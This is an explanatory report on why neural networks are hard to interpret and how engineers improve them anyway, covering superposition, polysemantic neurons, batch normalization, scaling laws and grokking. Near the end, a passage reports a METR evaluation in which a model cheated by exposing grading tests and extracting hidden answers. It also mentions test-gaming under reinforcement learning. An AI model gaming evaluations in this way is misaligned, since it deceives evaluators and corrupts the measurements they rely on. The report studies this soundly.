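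Some neurons are easy to read even though training does not reward readability. *Curve Detectors* describes a family of neurons that respond to curves at different angles and have no meaningful second function. They are in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network that Google built in 2014. Barez and colleagues report that researchers inspecting older language networks by hand found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

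A tool can undo a change of basis if it can find the right basis. Developers can instead change the training, as with the weight-sparse models, which had more readable circuits but were less capable at a given size. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, favoured something closer to this second approach in a talk in October 2024. Xataka's *El miedo a la IA nace de nuestra incapacidad para entender* reports that he did not expect anyone ever to interpret the inside of neural networks, but hoped developers could break the process an AI uses to reach its answers into interpretable parts.

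### Concepts spread over many neurons

In a distributed representation, several neurons together represent a concept, and each neuron also helps represent other concepts. Barez and colleagues trace the idea to work by Geoffrey Hinton and others in 1986. *God Help Us, Let’s Try To Learn About Mechanistic Interpretability Techniques* gives a toy example in which neurons 1 and 2 firing together mean "cat", 1 and 3 mean "chair", and 2 and 3 mean "bread". Three neurons form only three pairs, so this represents no more concepts than using one neuron for each, but 100 neurons form 4,950 pairs. Studying neuron 1 alone would not reveal what such a network represents.

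Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several things that people see as unrelated. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* cites two such neurons in ResNet50, an image classifier. One responds to lipstick and wild boars, and the other to clock faces, combination locks and tall birds that walk on the ground. The best-known case is a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars.

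*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which researchers observe, from superposition, a hypothesis about its cause. According to the hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature has a direction in the space of activations, and the directions overlap.

The smallest useful example has three features and two neurons. Let the features be three topics that a text might mention: chess, kettles and tax law. Two neurons give a flat plane, with the activation of neuron 1 on one axis and that of neuron 2 on the other. Three directions in this plane can be 120 degrees apart:

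- chess is (1, 0);
- kettles is (−0.5, 0.866);
- tax law is (−0.5, −0.866).

The network adds up the directions of the topics that are present. The next layer reads a topic by taking the dot product of this sum with that topic's direction, which means multiplying the matching coordinates and adding the products. It then replaces any negative reading with zero.

For a text about chess alone, the activations are (1, 0). The readings are 1 for chess and −0.5 for each of the other topics. Clipping the negative readings to zero leaves 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. A text about chess and kettles gives (0.5, 0.866). The readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so after clipping, both topics appear at half strength. If all three topics are present, their directions cancel and every reading is zero.

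This arrangement lowers the average error when the topics rarely appear together. Suppose each appears in 1% of texts, independently of the others. A network without overlap could represent chess and kettles with one neuron each and leave out tax law. Its squared error would be 1 on every text about tax law, which averages to 0.01 over all texts. With overlapping directions, there is no error unless a text contains more than one of the topics. Exactly two appear together in about 0.03% of texts, with a squared error of 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.5, and all three appear together in one text in a million, with an error of 3. The average is about 0.00015, roughly 66 times lower than without overlap. If each topic appeared in half of all texts, overlap would do slightly worse, with an average error of 0.56 compared with 0.5 for leaving out tax law.

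Gradient descent lowers the average error, so it is likely to favour overlap for features that are rare and seldom occur together. This overlap makes the network harder to read. Neuron 1 has the same activation, −0.5, for kettles and for tax law, so a reader must look at neuron 2 as well to tell them apart. She must also find the three directions herself. The errors occur on rare combinations of features, which ordinary tests will probably miss but which matter to anyone who wants to rule out a behaviour.

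Tighter packing can produce plainly false readings. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* describes two neurons that hold five concepts, where "dog" and "heart" together might look like "apple". If the five concepts are directions spaced 72 degrees apart, the sum of two that are not neighbours points in the direction of the concept between them. That absent concept then has a reading of 0.62, while the two that are present each have a reading of 0.19.

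There is good evidence that language models use overlapping directions in at least one place, the output layer. A model has to represent tens of thousands of different tokens (words and pieces of words) in a space of a few thousand dimensions. The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably* describes how Yizhou Liu, Ziming Liu and Jeff Gore examined the output layers of four families of open models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. All the tokens were represented, their directions overlapped, and the overlap was inversely proportional to the width of the model, as the researchers' theory predicted. But these directions represent tokens, so the result does not show what any single neuron in the middle of a model responds to.

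The evidence about neurons is less direct. In 2023, Gurnee and colleagues trained simple detectors on the activations of several language models. They found many polysemantic neurons, and small combinations of these neurons were enough to recover a concept cleanly. Superposition predicts this, but polysemanticity can also occur without it. *MonoQPM* (2026) studies a type of image classifier in which researchers can examine polysemanticity without the complication of superposition, and the classifier still has polysemantic features to split.

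Some features may span several directions instead of one. Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* collects evidence that models arrange the days of the week and the months of the year in a loop. A single neuron would then show only a day's position along one axis of the loop, and several days would share that neuron.

Better tools can remove part of this obstacle. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a consensus that researchers should study the underlying features instead of individual neurons. The usual tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that separates activations into a larger number of features. But different teams have got different results from the same model, so it is not clear that the tool finds the features the network uses.

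### Neurons that act together

Even correct labels for every neuron would not explain a network's behaviour. Suppose one neuron in the refund network is active when the customer attached a photograph, and another when the customer is new to the shop. A neuron in the next layer adds the two activations, subtracts 1 and replaces negative results with zero, so it is active only for new customers who attached a photograph. If an engineer switches the photograph neuron on by hand, the later neuron becomes active for a new customer but stays inactive for an existing one. She therefore can't predict what the photograph neuron does to a refund from its label alone, even though the label is accurate.

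The number of possible combinations of neurons grows much faster than the number of neurons. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs, and larger groups can matter too. Most combinations probably do nothing of interest, and researchers can trace the important ones for a chosen behaviour. For example, *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah, Cammarata and others, describes how InceptionV1 detects cars by combining detectors for wheels and windows. Better tools can make such tracing faster, but they are much less likely to let anyone check every combination on every possible input.

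### Concepts without a name

A neuron can also look polysemantic because the observer lacks the right concept. A reader's comment on *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* describes a hypothetical neuron that becomes more active when a system is warmer and when two separate gases mix. The observer decides that the neuron has two meanings, but it is tracking entropy, which physicists took a long time to define.

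*The Beauty of Something Grown*, from the newsletter Hyperdimensional, gives a similar, made-up example of a neuron that responds to red sports cars, kiwifruit, warships, insulin and racing bicycle parts. The connection is that Italy makes or grows all of them.

This explanation is hard to trust because people can find a connection between almost any two things. For ResNet50's neuron, somebody might suggest that a lipstick and a boar's tusk are both short, tapered objects near a mouth. That remains a guess until it correctly predicts which new images will activate the neuron. *What are polysemantic neurons* describes such a test for a neuron that responds to cats and cars. If the neuron detected "sleekness", a ferret or a snake should activate it too. The article reports that researchers tried this on similar neurons, and only cats and cars activated them.

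### "Neural Networks Are Already Clean"

Cammarata has now proposed a different shared property for the InceptionV1 neuron. He argues that it detects a V shape, which appears in both a cat's pointed face and the front of a car seen at an angle. His essay, *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, was published on 15 October 2026 on the website of Goodfire, the interpretability company where he works.

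This explanation has passed some of the tests that "sleekness" failed. The neuron also responds to foxes' faces, V-shaped flames, the corner of a pool table and the nose of a bullet train. It does not respond to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell, and round shapes push its activation in the opposite direction. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, Cammarata told MIT Technology Review that he saw the pattern in about five seconds, after studying the model for thousands of hours. A revision of 30 October clarifies that the neuron does still detect cats and cars, which share the V shape.

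Cammarata argues more broadly that most apparent polysemanticity comes from what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and then extends to related ones. His example is a neuron that detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Gradient descent could plausibly produce such a chain. Once later layers use the neuron to predict what follows "diy", activating it for "do it yourself" also lowers the loss, and this may take a smaller change than creating a new detector.

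Recursive generalization and superposition both make one neuron respond to several things. In superposition, these things can be unrelated as long as they rarely occur together, whereas in recursive generalization they share a neuron because they are related in a way that is useful for the network's task. Cammarata therefore prefers to ask what a neuron lets through to the rest of the network and what it keeps out, instead of which object it stands for. He also recommends trying to describe a neuron without listing nouns.

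Some of his cases made sense once he looked more closely. One neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr", but also to some Bengali text and to strings in Base64, a code that turns data into letters and digits. When he decoded the strings and translated the Bengali, he found "pr" in both.

### What the percentages measure

The figures that drew most attention come from three counts of readable neurons.

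| Share | Network | What the count covers | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.7%, from 2023 | GPT-2 XL | All 307,200 neurons | A short explanation by GPT-4 captures more than half the variance in the neuron's activation |
| About 70%, from 2026 | GPT-2 XL | A random sample of 500 neurons | The neuron has one main meaning |
| About 90%, from 2026 | Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba | Neuron poles | The pole has one main job, often with small related offshoots |

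*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* reports that GPT-4 could explain 5,203 neurons well enough to pass the test, which is evidently where the 1.7% comes from. Cammarata got the later figure for the same network using modern AI tools. The sample of 500 neurons is large enough, since chance in choosing them could move the later figure by only about four percentage points either way. The bigger problem is that the test changed along with the tools.

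A neuron might respond equally strongly to "iy" in 1% of a text and to "do it yourself" in another 1.5%. An explanation that mentions only "iy" would capture about 39% of the variance and fail the 2023 test. A person who counts "do it yourself" as an offshoot could still decide that the neuron has one main meaning. The rise from 1.7% to 70% may reflect both better explanations and a more lenient test, and the two figures alone don't show how much each contributed. Applying the 2023 test to new explanations of the same 500 neurons would separate the two effects.

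The 90% figure is also a share of poles rather than of whole neurons. In many modern language models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative. Head Topics calls the two ends of this range the neuron's poles. A neuron that is positive for chess and negative for kettles has two jobs, but each of its poles has one. So even if 90% of poles have one job, the share of whole neurons with one job could be much lower.

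A high share of clean poles does not rule out superposition either. In the example with three topics, only chess makes neuron 1 positive, while kettles and tax law make it negative. Only kettles make neuron 2 positive, and only tax law makes it negative. Three of the four poles respond to a single topic, even though the example has more features than neurons. Packing in many more features per neuron would probably lower the share, so the Qwen3-32B result still counts against the idea that most neurons respond to many unrelated things.

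In the same audit, about 7% of poles had two related jobs, and Cammarata could not yet explain 2 to 4%. Head Topics notes that the figures depend on the thresholds chosen. Cammarata writes that models with up to trillions of parameters gave similar results, but leaves the details to a technical companion paper. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* describes that paper as still to come, and nobody outside Goodfire can properly check the audit without it.

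### How far the essay changes the picture

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", IBTimes UK reports. He thinks the essay defines a single meaning too loosely, and several of its examples still look polysemantic to him. This is hard to settle because each step in the chain from "iy" to "do it yourself" is reasonable, but a long enough chain of reasonable steps could connect almost anything. Saying that a neuron has one meaning is informative only if some possible neurons would not fit the definition.

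Nanda also doubts that a partial reading can guarantee anything about the whole. Hindustan Times reports his example of a neuron for pointed objects that, when it fires together with one for socks, could contribute to a plan to take over the world. The example is deliberately absurd, but the problem it illustrates would remain even if Cammarata were right about every neuron. Head Topics reports a related objection, that a full understanding has to explain how neurons connect to form circuits. Cammarata also proposes studying the connections, but his percentages count neurons and poles, not how much of a model's behaviour anyone can explain.

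Exame's *Uma nova teoria pode ajudar a decifrar o ‘pensamento’ da IA* (2026) notes that he presents the essay as a working hypothesis and separates his observations from his more speculative expectations. He also calls the language-model audit preliminary. He still lists superposition as a possible cause of polysemanticity, along with poor tools, poor explanations and networks that learned badly.

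Independent work supports part of his case. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary neurons were as sparse a set of features as the ones sparse autoencoders produce, and they traced circuits using the neurons directly. This weakens the argument that researchers must always translate neurons into something else before studying them. It doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, because a small group of neurons can carry out a step even if each neuron also has other functions.

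There is evidence on the other side from InceptionV1 itself, where *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to the early layers and split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner parts. Cammarata could reply, perhaps correctly in some cases, that these parts are offshoots of one meaning, but they were still easier to read than the original neurons.

The cat-and-car neuron is no longer good evidence that networks pack concepts together arbitrarily, and the 1.7% figure probably made neurons seem much less readable than they are. Superposition remains well supported for the directions of tokens, and it may explain why some neurons don't fit a single description. The dispute matters less to someone who needs to rule out a behaviour. Even if the shop's engineers had an accurate label for every neuron in the refund network, they would still have to work out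 whether any combination of activations could make it approve $900 for an undamaged item.

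## How engineers improve a system they cannot explain

Engineers have greatly improved neural networks over the past decade, although they still cannot explain most of what happens inside them. They can do this because improving a system takes less knowledge than explaining it. An engineer can score two versions of a system and keep the one that scores better. Repeating this raises the score, even if she never learns why one version beat another.

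Suppose the shop's engineers train two refund networks and test both on 5,000 old requests that they left out of the training data. Network A matches the staff's decision on 94% of them and network B on 95.5%, so the engineers keep B. They can make that choice without knowing what any neuron in either network does.

The method needs a supply of new versions, some of them better than the current one. Nearly all random changes to a working network make it worse or make no difference. Gradient descent is a much better source of changes to the parameters. Engineers find improvements to everything else by trial and error, which is slower.

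### Choosing parameters and choosing designs

The gradient measures how a network's loss would change if each parameter were changed slightly. An engineer could estimate this by nudging one parameter, measuring the loss, putting the parameter back and repeating the process for the rest, but a network with a billion parameters would need a billion measurements for each step of training. Calculating the gradient directly takes only a few times as much computation as running the network once. The training code then adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, without using any information about what each parameter is for.

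Engineers have no shortcut for most design choices, such as which fixed function the neurons apply or which documents to leave out of the training data. They train a network each way and compare the results. In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) expect theory to catch up eventually, but they write that today's training methods were "discovered largely through trial and error rather than first principles".

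*GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (Shazeer, 2020) is an unusually frank example. Shazeer replaced some of the neurons in the Transformer, the architecture most language models use, with "gated" versions. A gated neuron computes two different weighted sums instead of one, usually passes the first through the fixed function, and multiplies the results. If that function replaces negative sums with zero, sums of 2 and 0.5 give an activation of 1, and sums of −2 and 0.5 give 0.

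Shazeer gave all the versions the same number of parameters and the same amount of computation, then measured their loss on text they had not seen in training. The standard version reached 1.677. The best gated version, GEGLU, reached 1.633, and SwiGLU reached 1.636. Two other functions without gating did slightly worse than the standard one. He also trained each version four times in shorter runs, and the advantage of the best gated versions was far larger than the variation between runs. This was good evidence that gating helped, but it did not show why. Shazeer offered no explanation and wrote, "we attribute their success, as all else, to divine benevolence".

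Gated units became widely successful. Six years later, *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) still calls the theoretical reasons for their success "poorly understood" and proposes an explanation based on how gating affects the course of training.

Which design looks best can depend on the measure used. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) compared many proposed changes with a standard Transformer. GEGLU again did well, lowering the final loss from 1.865 to 1.807. Another gated version, ReGLU, lowered the loss to 1.832, but its score on a set of factual questions fell from 24.60 to 21.96. Some of that fall may be chance, but an engineer would adopt ReGLU based on the loss alone and reject it based on the questions alone.

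Engineers also keep methods they know are crude. A single unusual batch can produce a huge gradient, and the resulting step can undo thousands of earlier ones. The usual remedy is gradient clipping, which shrinks any gradient longer than a chosen limit. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), a textbook, calls this "a hack" whose side effects are hard to analyse, but recommends it because it works.

The network with the highest score is usually not as good as its score suggests. If the shop's engineers score 100 equally good networks on 5,000 requests, one will score highest by luck. With a true agreement rate of 95% and independent errors, its score will be about 0.8 percentage points too high. The engineers can correct for this by scoring the winner once more on fresh requests, which also requires no knowledge of the mechanism.

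### The case of batch normalization

Engineers usually have a reason for trying a new design, but the design can be good even if the reason is wrong. This was the case with batch normalization, one of the most successful techniques in the field.

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015) introduced batch normalization at Google. For each neuron, it takes the weighted sums for all the examples in a training batch, subtracts their average from each and divides by their standard deviation. Suppose the sums for four refund requests are 2, 4, 6 and 8. Their average is 5 and their standard deviation is about 2.24, so the normalized values are −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. If a change in an earlier layer doubled all four sums, the normalized values would stay the same.

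The network then multiplies the values by one learned number and adds another, which lets training restore the original scale if that lowers the loss. After training, the network may receive only one request at a time, so it uses averages saved from the training data.

With batch normalization, a leading image classifier needed one-fourteenth as many training steps to reach the same accuracy. A group of such networks beat the best published result on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, and was more accurate than human raters.

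Ioffe and Szegedy explained this by what they called internal covariate shift, the change in a layer's inputs when training adjusts the layers before it. Suppose a neuron in the refund network relies on an earlier neuron whose activation is 1 for damaged items. If a training step changes that activation to 0.4, the later neuron's weights no longer suit its inputs, and training has to adjust them again. Batch normalization holds the average and spread of the inputs steady, so the later layers should need less readjustment and learn faster.

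This explanation is sensible, and people soon treated it as settled. *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* (2018) criticises the original paper for presenting speculation as technical fact, and quotes a later paper that calls it "well-known" that internal covariate shift makes deep networks hard to train.

In the same year, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested the explanation directly in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). If batch normalization helps because it steadies the inputs to later layers, then making those inputs unsteady again should remove the benefit. They trained three versions of an image classifier on a standard collection of small photographs: one without batch normalization, one with it in the usual form, and one with random noise added immediately after it. The average and spread of the noise changed at every training step, so the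 later layers received even less steady inputs than in the network without batch normalization.

The noisy version trained almost as well as the usual one, and both did much better than the version without batch normalization. The same amount of noise stopped the plain network from training at all, so the noise was strong enough to matter.

The average and spread of the inputs may be the wrong things to measure when testing the 2015 explanation, so Santurkar and colleagues also tried a measure closer to the idea of a moving target. They computed the gradient for one layer, updated all the layers before it, and computed the gradient again. A large difference means that changes in earlier layers have altered the adjustment that layer needs. The difference was often larger in networks with batch normalization, yet those networks performed better.

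Santurkar and colleagues proposed a different explanation, that batch normalization smooths the loss landscape. Each point on the ground in this landscape is a setting of the parameters, the height is the loss, and the gradient is the slope at the network's current position. If the ground is rugged, the slope a short distance away may be completely different, so engineers have to take tiny steps. They found that with batch normalization, the gradient changed far less along the direction of a step than in the plain network, by close to a factor of 100 early in training. Other ways of normalizing that made the inputs less steady also smoothed the landscape and worked about as well.

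Bjorck, Gomes and colleagues (2018) concluded in *Understanding Batch Normalization* that batch normalization helps mostly by making large steps safe, because it stops activations from growing out of control from layer to layer. Their 110-layer image classifier trained well with batch normalization at a learning rate (step size) of 0.1. Without it, they had to reduce the rate to 0.0001, and training took about 2,400 passes through the data instead of 165. When they trained the normalized network at that lower rate, it did no better than the unnormalized one. This explanation fits well with a smoother loss landscape, but it attributes the benefit to limiting the size of the activations.

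The smoothing explanation also has problems. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021), in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, found no evidence that batch normalization makes the landscape smoother along the path that training follows, at least when each step uses the whole training set. Textbooks disagree too. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) and *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) still introduce batch normalization with the 2015 explanation. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) describes the two explanations as complementary, but smoothing as easier to test.

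The noise experiment is strong evidence against the 2015 explanation in its original form, and no other explanation has become as widely accepted as that one was. Ioffe and Szegedy tried batch normalization because they expected it to reduce internal covariate shift, but other engineers kept using it because of its training results, even after the explanation came into doubt.

### Predicting the loss

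Trial and error is expensive when each trial means training a large language model, so developers test their designs on small networks and extrapolate. This works because the loss falls in a regular way as networks grow, a pattern called a scaling law. Simon and colleagues report that, for a given family of architectures, the loss depends predictably on only the size of the network, the amount of data and the amount of computation.

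A common form of the law is

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data, since nobody can predict the next word of a text with certainty. The second term is the cost of having a limited network, and the third is the cost of having limited data.

Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published the best-known fit in 2022. They trained more than 400 language models and found E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For a network with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens of data, the formula gives

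1.69 + 406.4/(70 billion)^0.34 + 410.7/(1.4 trillion)^0.28 = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 ≈ 1.937.

DeepMind already had a larger model called Gopher, with 280 billion parameters, trained on 300 billion tokens. The same formula predicts a loss of about 1.993 for Gopher. It predicts a lower loss for the smaller network, which uses more data but takes roughly the same compute to train. DeepMind trained that network, called Chinchilla, and it beat Gopher on most tests, even though none of the 400 models used to fit the formula had been nearly as large.

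In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI concluded from a scaling law that developers should use most of any extra computation to train larger networks. Hoffmann and colleagues later corrected this, finding that the amount of training data should grow about as fast as the network.

In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI, a research institute, found that the numbers in the DeepMind paper's formula also needed correcting. They recovered most of the data points from a plot in the paper, and the published formula fitted them poorly. Their new fit had E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366.

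| Network | Predicted loss, 2022 fit | Predicted loss, 2024 fit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gopher: 280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens | 1.993 | 2.000 |
| Chinchilla: 70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens | 1.937 | 1.974 |

Both fits predict that Chinchilla will perform better, but its predicted advantage is less than half as large in the new fit. The estimate of E rose from 1.69 to 1.82, a much larger change than in the predictions for these two networks, because E describes an infinitely large network, far beyond any that engineers have trained. So scaling laws are more reliable for the next network in a series than for much larger networks in the distant future.

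Nobody knows why the loss follows this kind of curve. Simon and colleagues list several possible explanations, including patterns in the data and the overlap of features inside the network. They add that no theory can yet reliably predict the exponents α and β, so engineers have to measure them.

### Predicting abilities

A forecast of the loss gives little information about any particular ability, because the loss is an average over all kinds of text. Suppose one token in 10,000 is the answer to an arithmetic problem. If a network raises the probability it gives the right answer from 1% to 99%, its loss on those tokens falls by about 4.6, but its average loss falls by only 0.0005. That is roughly a hundredth of the difference between Gopher and Chinchilla under the 2022 fit. The loss curve could therefore look the same whether or not the network learned arithmetic.

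Smooth progress can also look sudden. If a task requires ten correct steps in a row and the network gets each step right 70% of the time, it completes the task about 3% of the time. At 95% per step, it completes the task about 60% of the time. Someone who tests only whether the network finishes the task would see it go from almost always failing to usually succeeding. The success rate for single steps would have given some warning, but only if engineers had known in advance which task to break into steps.

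A developer can therefore have a good forecast of the next network's loss and still not know whether the network will be able to write a working exploit or translate a language with few speakers. The developer also cannot tell from the loss whether the network will have faults that the last one lacked.

### A proposed science of training

Simon and colleagues accept that engineers make little use of theory when they train networks day to day, but they think this will change. They argue that researchers are assembling a "learning mechanics", a mathematical theory that would predict broad quantities such as a network's loss and how its weights move during training. Their most persuasive general point is that researchers can observe everything that happens in training, so the obstacle to a theory is complexity rather than lack of access.

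Two of their results are precise enough to show what such a theory might look like. One concerns the size of training steps. The network with one weight from the start of this report had a best weight of 1.5, and at a learning rate of 0.1 its weight went from 0.5 to 1.3 to 1.46. Its distance from 1.5 shrank from 1 to 0.2 to 0.04. Each step multiplied the distance by

1 − (learning rate × curvature) = 1 − (0.1 × 8) = 0.2.

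The curvature measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes, and for this network it is always 8. At a learning rate of 0.25, the multiplier is −1, and the weight jumps back and forth between 0.5 and 2.5 forever. At 0.3, the multiplier is −1.4, so each jump lands further from the minimum than the last. In general, training on a loss of this simple shape fails when the curvature is greater than 2 divided by the learning rate.

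In a real network, the curvature changes during training and differs from one direction to another. Cohen and colleagues measured it in the direction where it was greatest. In many networks, this maximum rose until it reached 2 divided by the learning rate, which is 200 for a rate of 0.01. By the simple rule, training should then have failed. Instead, the curvature stayed at or just above the limit, while the loss jumped up and down but continued to fall over longer periods. When Cohen and colleagues lowered the learning rate partway through training, the curvature began to rise again towards the new limit.

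Textbook theory did not predict this. Researchers have since explained fairly well why the curvature stops at the limit. When it goes too high, the weights swing back and forth, and the swings push the network towards a part of the landscape with less curvature. It is still unclear why the curvature rises in the first place for realistic networks.

The result also needs adjusting for ordinary training, because Cohen and colleagues used the whole training set for every step, while engineers nearly always use small batches. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) describes research showing that in the basic form of small-batch training, a different measure of curvature settles at the same limit. With momentum, a common addition that carries part of each step into the next, the level where it settles also depends on batch size.

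The other result makes it cheaper to choose a learning rate for a large network. The best rate usually changes as a network gets wider, so one that worked for a small network may be bad for a large one. Greg Yang and colleagues analysed what happens as the width goes to infinity and derived rules for adjusting the starting weights and learning rates of different layers. With these rules, the best basic learning rate stays almost the same for Transformers of very different widths. Engineers can try many values on a cheap network, then use the best one for an expensive network that they can afford to train only once. Theory has replaced a good deal of trial and error, but Simon and colleagues admit that the mathematics concerns infinitely wide networks and doesn't fully explain why the rules work so well at practical sizes.

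These successes concern how networks train. An engineer could know the refund network's best learning rate, final curvature and loss, and still not know why it refused the customer with the broken vase. Simon and colleagues make a similar point. They compare their theory, learning mechanics, to physics and the study of a trained network's mechanisms to biology, and they expect their theory to be too low-level to answer questions about meaning on its own.

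They also respond to the objection that people have looked for a theory of neural networks for decades without finding one. They point out that large, successful networks are recent, that experiments on them are quick and cheap, and that major sciences have usually taken several decades to develop. This is a fair answer to anyone who thinks a theory is impossible, but it doesn't establish when there will be a theory of language models, which they expect to be "a heavy lift".

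### Steam engines, gases and farm animals

Simon and colleagues cite the steam engine and the aeroplane as technologies that came before the science behind them. The newsletter Hyperdimensional also cites the steam engine. The dates support the steam example, since Thomas Newcomen built a working engine in 1712 and Sadi Carnot published the beginnings of thermodynamics in 1824.

Carnot's result, however, is a limit on the efficiency of any heat engine, whatever its parts. An engine with a boiler at 150 °C and a condenser at 40 °C can turn at most 26% of the heat it takes in into work. An engineer can use this limit to judge when further improvement is pointless, but not to find a fault such as a stuck valve.

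The builders of steam engines understood the parts of their machines but lacked general laws. Engineers who train neural networks already have some general laws, including the scaling laws, but understand little about the parts. They may soon have more laws, and the history of steam makes it reasonable to expect better ones. But that history gives little reason to expect those laws to explain a network's individual decisions.

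The physics of gases is a closer match for learning mechanics. Nobody can follow every molecule in a bottle, but the pressure depends only on the temperature, the volume and the number of molecules. Simon and colleagues hope for similar simplicity in large networks. Describing the gas as a whole is enough for people who fill bottles, because they care about the pressure and not single molecules. But users of a network care about single outputs. The shop would still object to a $900 refund for an undamaged item, even if the average loss were exactly as predicted.

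The engineers' method resembles breeding. Farmers improved wheat and cattle for thousands of years before anyone knew about genes, by breeding from the plants and animals that did best on some measure. They had not designed any of the parts, and they did not know what else they were selecting along with the trait they wanted. Breeders who chose chickens for fast growth, for example, also got chickens with weak legs.

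### What the score rewards

Selection favors whatever raises the score, and the score is never exactly what people want. The refund network gets a lower loss by agreeing with the staff's past decisions. If the staff were too generous to regular customers, a network that copies this habit will score better than a fairer one. Similarly, when a language model learns to program by reinforcement learning and the only check is whether its code passes some tests, a program that finds and prints the expected answers will earn the same reward as one that solves the problem.

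A recent evaluation shows how much this can matter. METR, which measures the abilities of AI systems, uses a figure called the 50% time horizon. This is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol more than 100 coding tasks that would take people between a few minutes and a day.

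In its June report, METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. It detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. On one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the tests METR would use to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

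| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

The model's behaviour is the same in every row, but the scoring rule changes the result by a factor of more than 20. Counting cheating as failure could understate the model's ability, because it might have been able to solve some of those tasks without cheating. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving out the cheating attempts removes all the data for several of the long tasks, which are the most informative. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement.

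The evaluation does not show how the model came to cheat, and METR notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often models cheat. But if cheating counts as success, a developer who chooses between two models by score alone could pick the one that is better at cheating and record the choice as an improvement in programming.

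## How much of the mechanism researchers have recovered

Researchers have worked out almost the whole mechanism of a few small networks. The best-known is a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons that Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained for *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It does addition modulo 113, which means it adds two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and gives the remainder after division by 113. For 100 + 20, the answer is 7.

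The network received each number as a separate symbol, with no indication that 8 comes after 7. The training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network soon got all of those right but still did badly on the others, as if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on the other pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. By then it must have been using a general method.

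### Adding by rotation

The method resembles addition on a clock. Each hour on a 12-hour clock spans 30 degrees, so 9 o'clock is at 270 degrees and 5 o'clock is at 150. Their sum is 420 degrees, which is one full turn plus 60 degrees, or 2 o'clock. That is the right answer modulo 12, because 9 + 5 = 14, which is 2 more than 12.

The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine. For 270 degrees these are 0 and −1, and for 150 degrees they are −0.866 and 0.5. Two school formulas give the cosine and sine of the sum:

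cos(A + B) = cos A × cos B − sin A × sin B = 0 × (−0.866) − (−1) × 0.5 = 0.5

sin(A + B) = sin A × cos B + cos A × sin B = (−1) × (−0.866) + 0 × 0.5 = 0.866

These are the cosine and sine of 60 degrees. The network approximates these products, then scores each possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum. The right answer scores 1 and the others score less.

The network uses five clocks at once, each with 113 positions instead of 12. On one of them, each number is 14 positions, or 44.6 degrees, further round than the number before. Eight such steps make 356.8 degrees, almost a full turn, so numbers eight apart nearly coincide. On this clock alone, an answer eight too high would score 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The other clocks use steps of 35, 41, 42 and 52 positions, which together separate the two answers. If all five clocks count equally,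 the right answer scores 5 in total and the answer eight too high scores about 1.4.

Nanda and colleagues first suspected this method because they saw regular waves in the weights and activations. But a pattern can be present in a network without affecting its answers, so they changed the network and checked whether the results fitted their account. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the outputs made the loss much higher, while removing everything except the five lowered it by 70%. They also found ten directions in the neurons' activations, one for the cosine and one for the sine of each frequency. Keeping only those directions halved the loss. Removing them raised it to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from treating all 113 answers as equally likely.

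The account is not perfect. A formula based on a single clock describes 433 of the 512 neurons well and the other 79 less well. But much of what the account leaves out seems useless, since the network does better without it.

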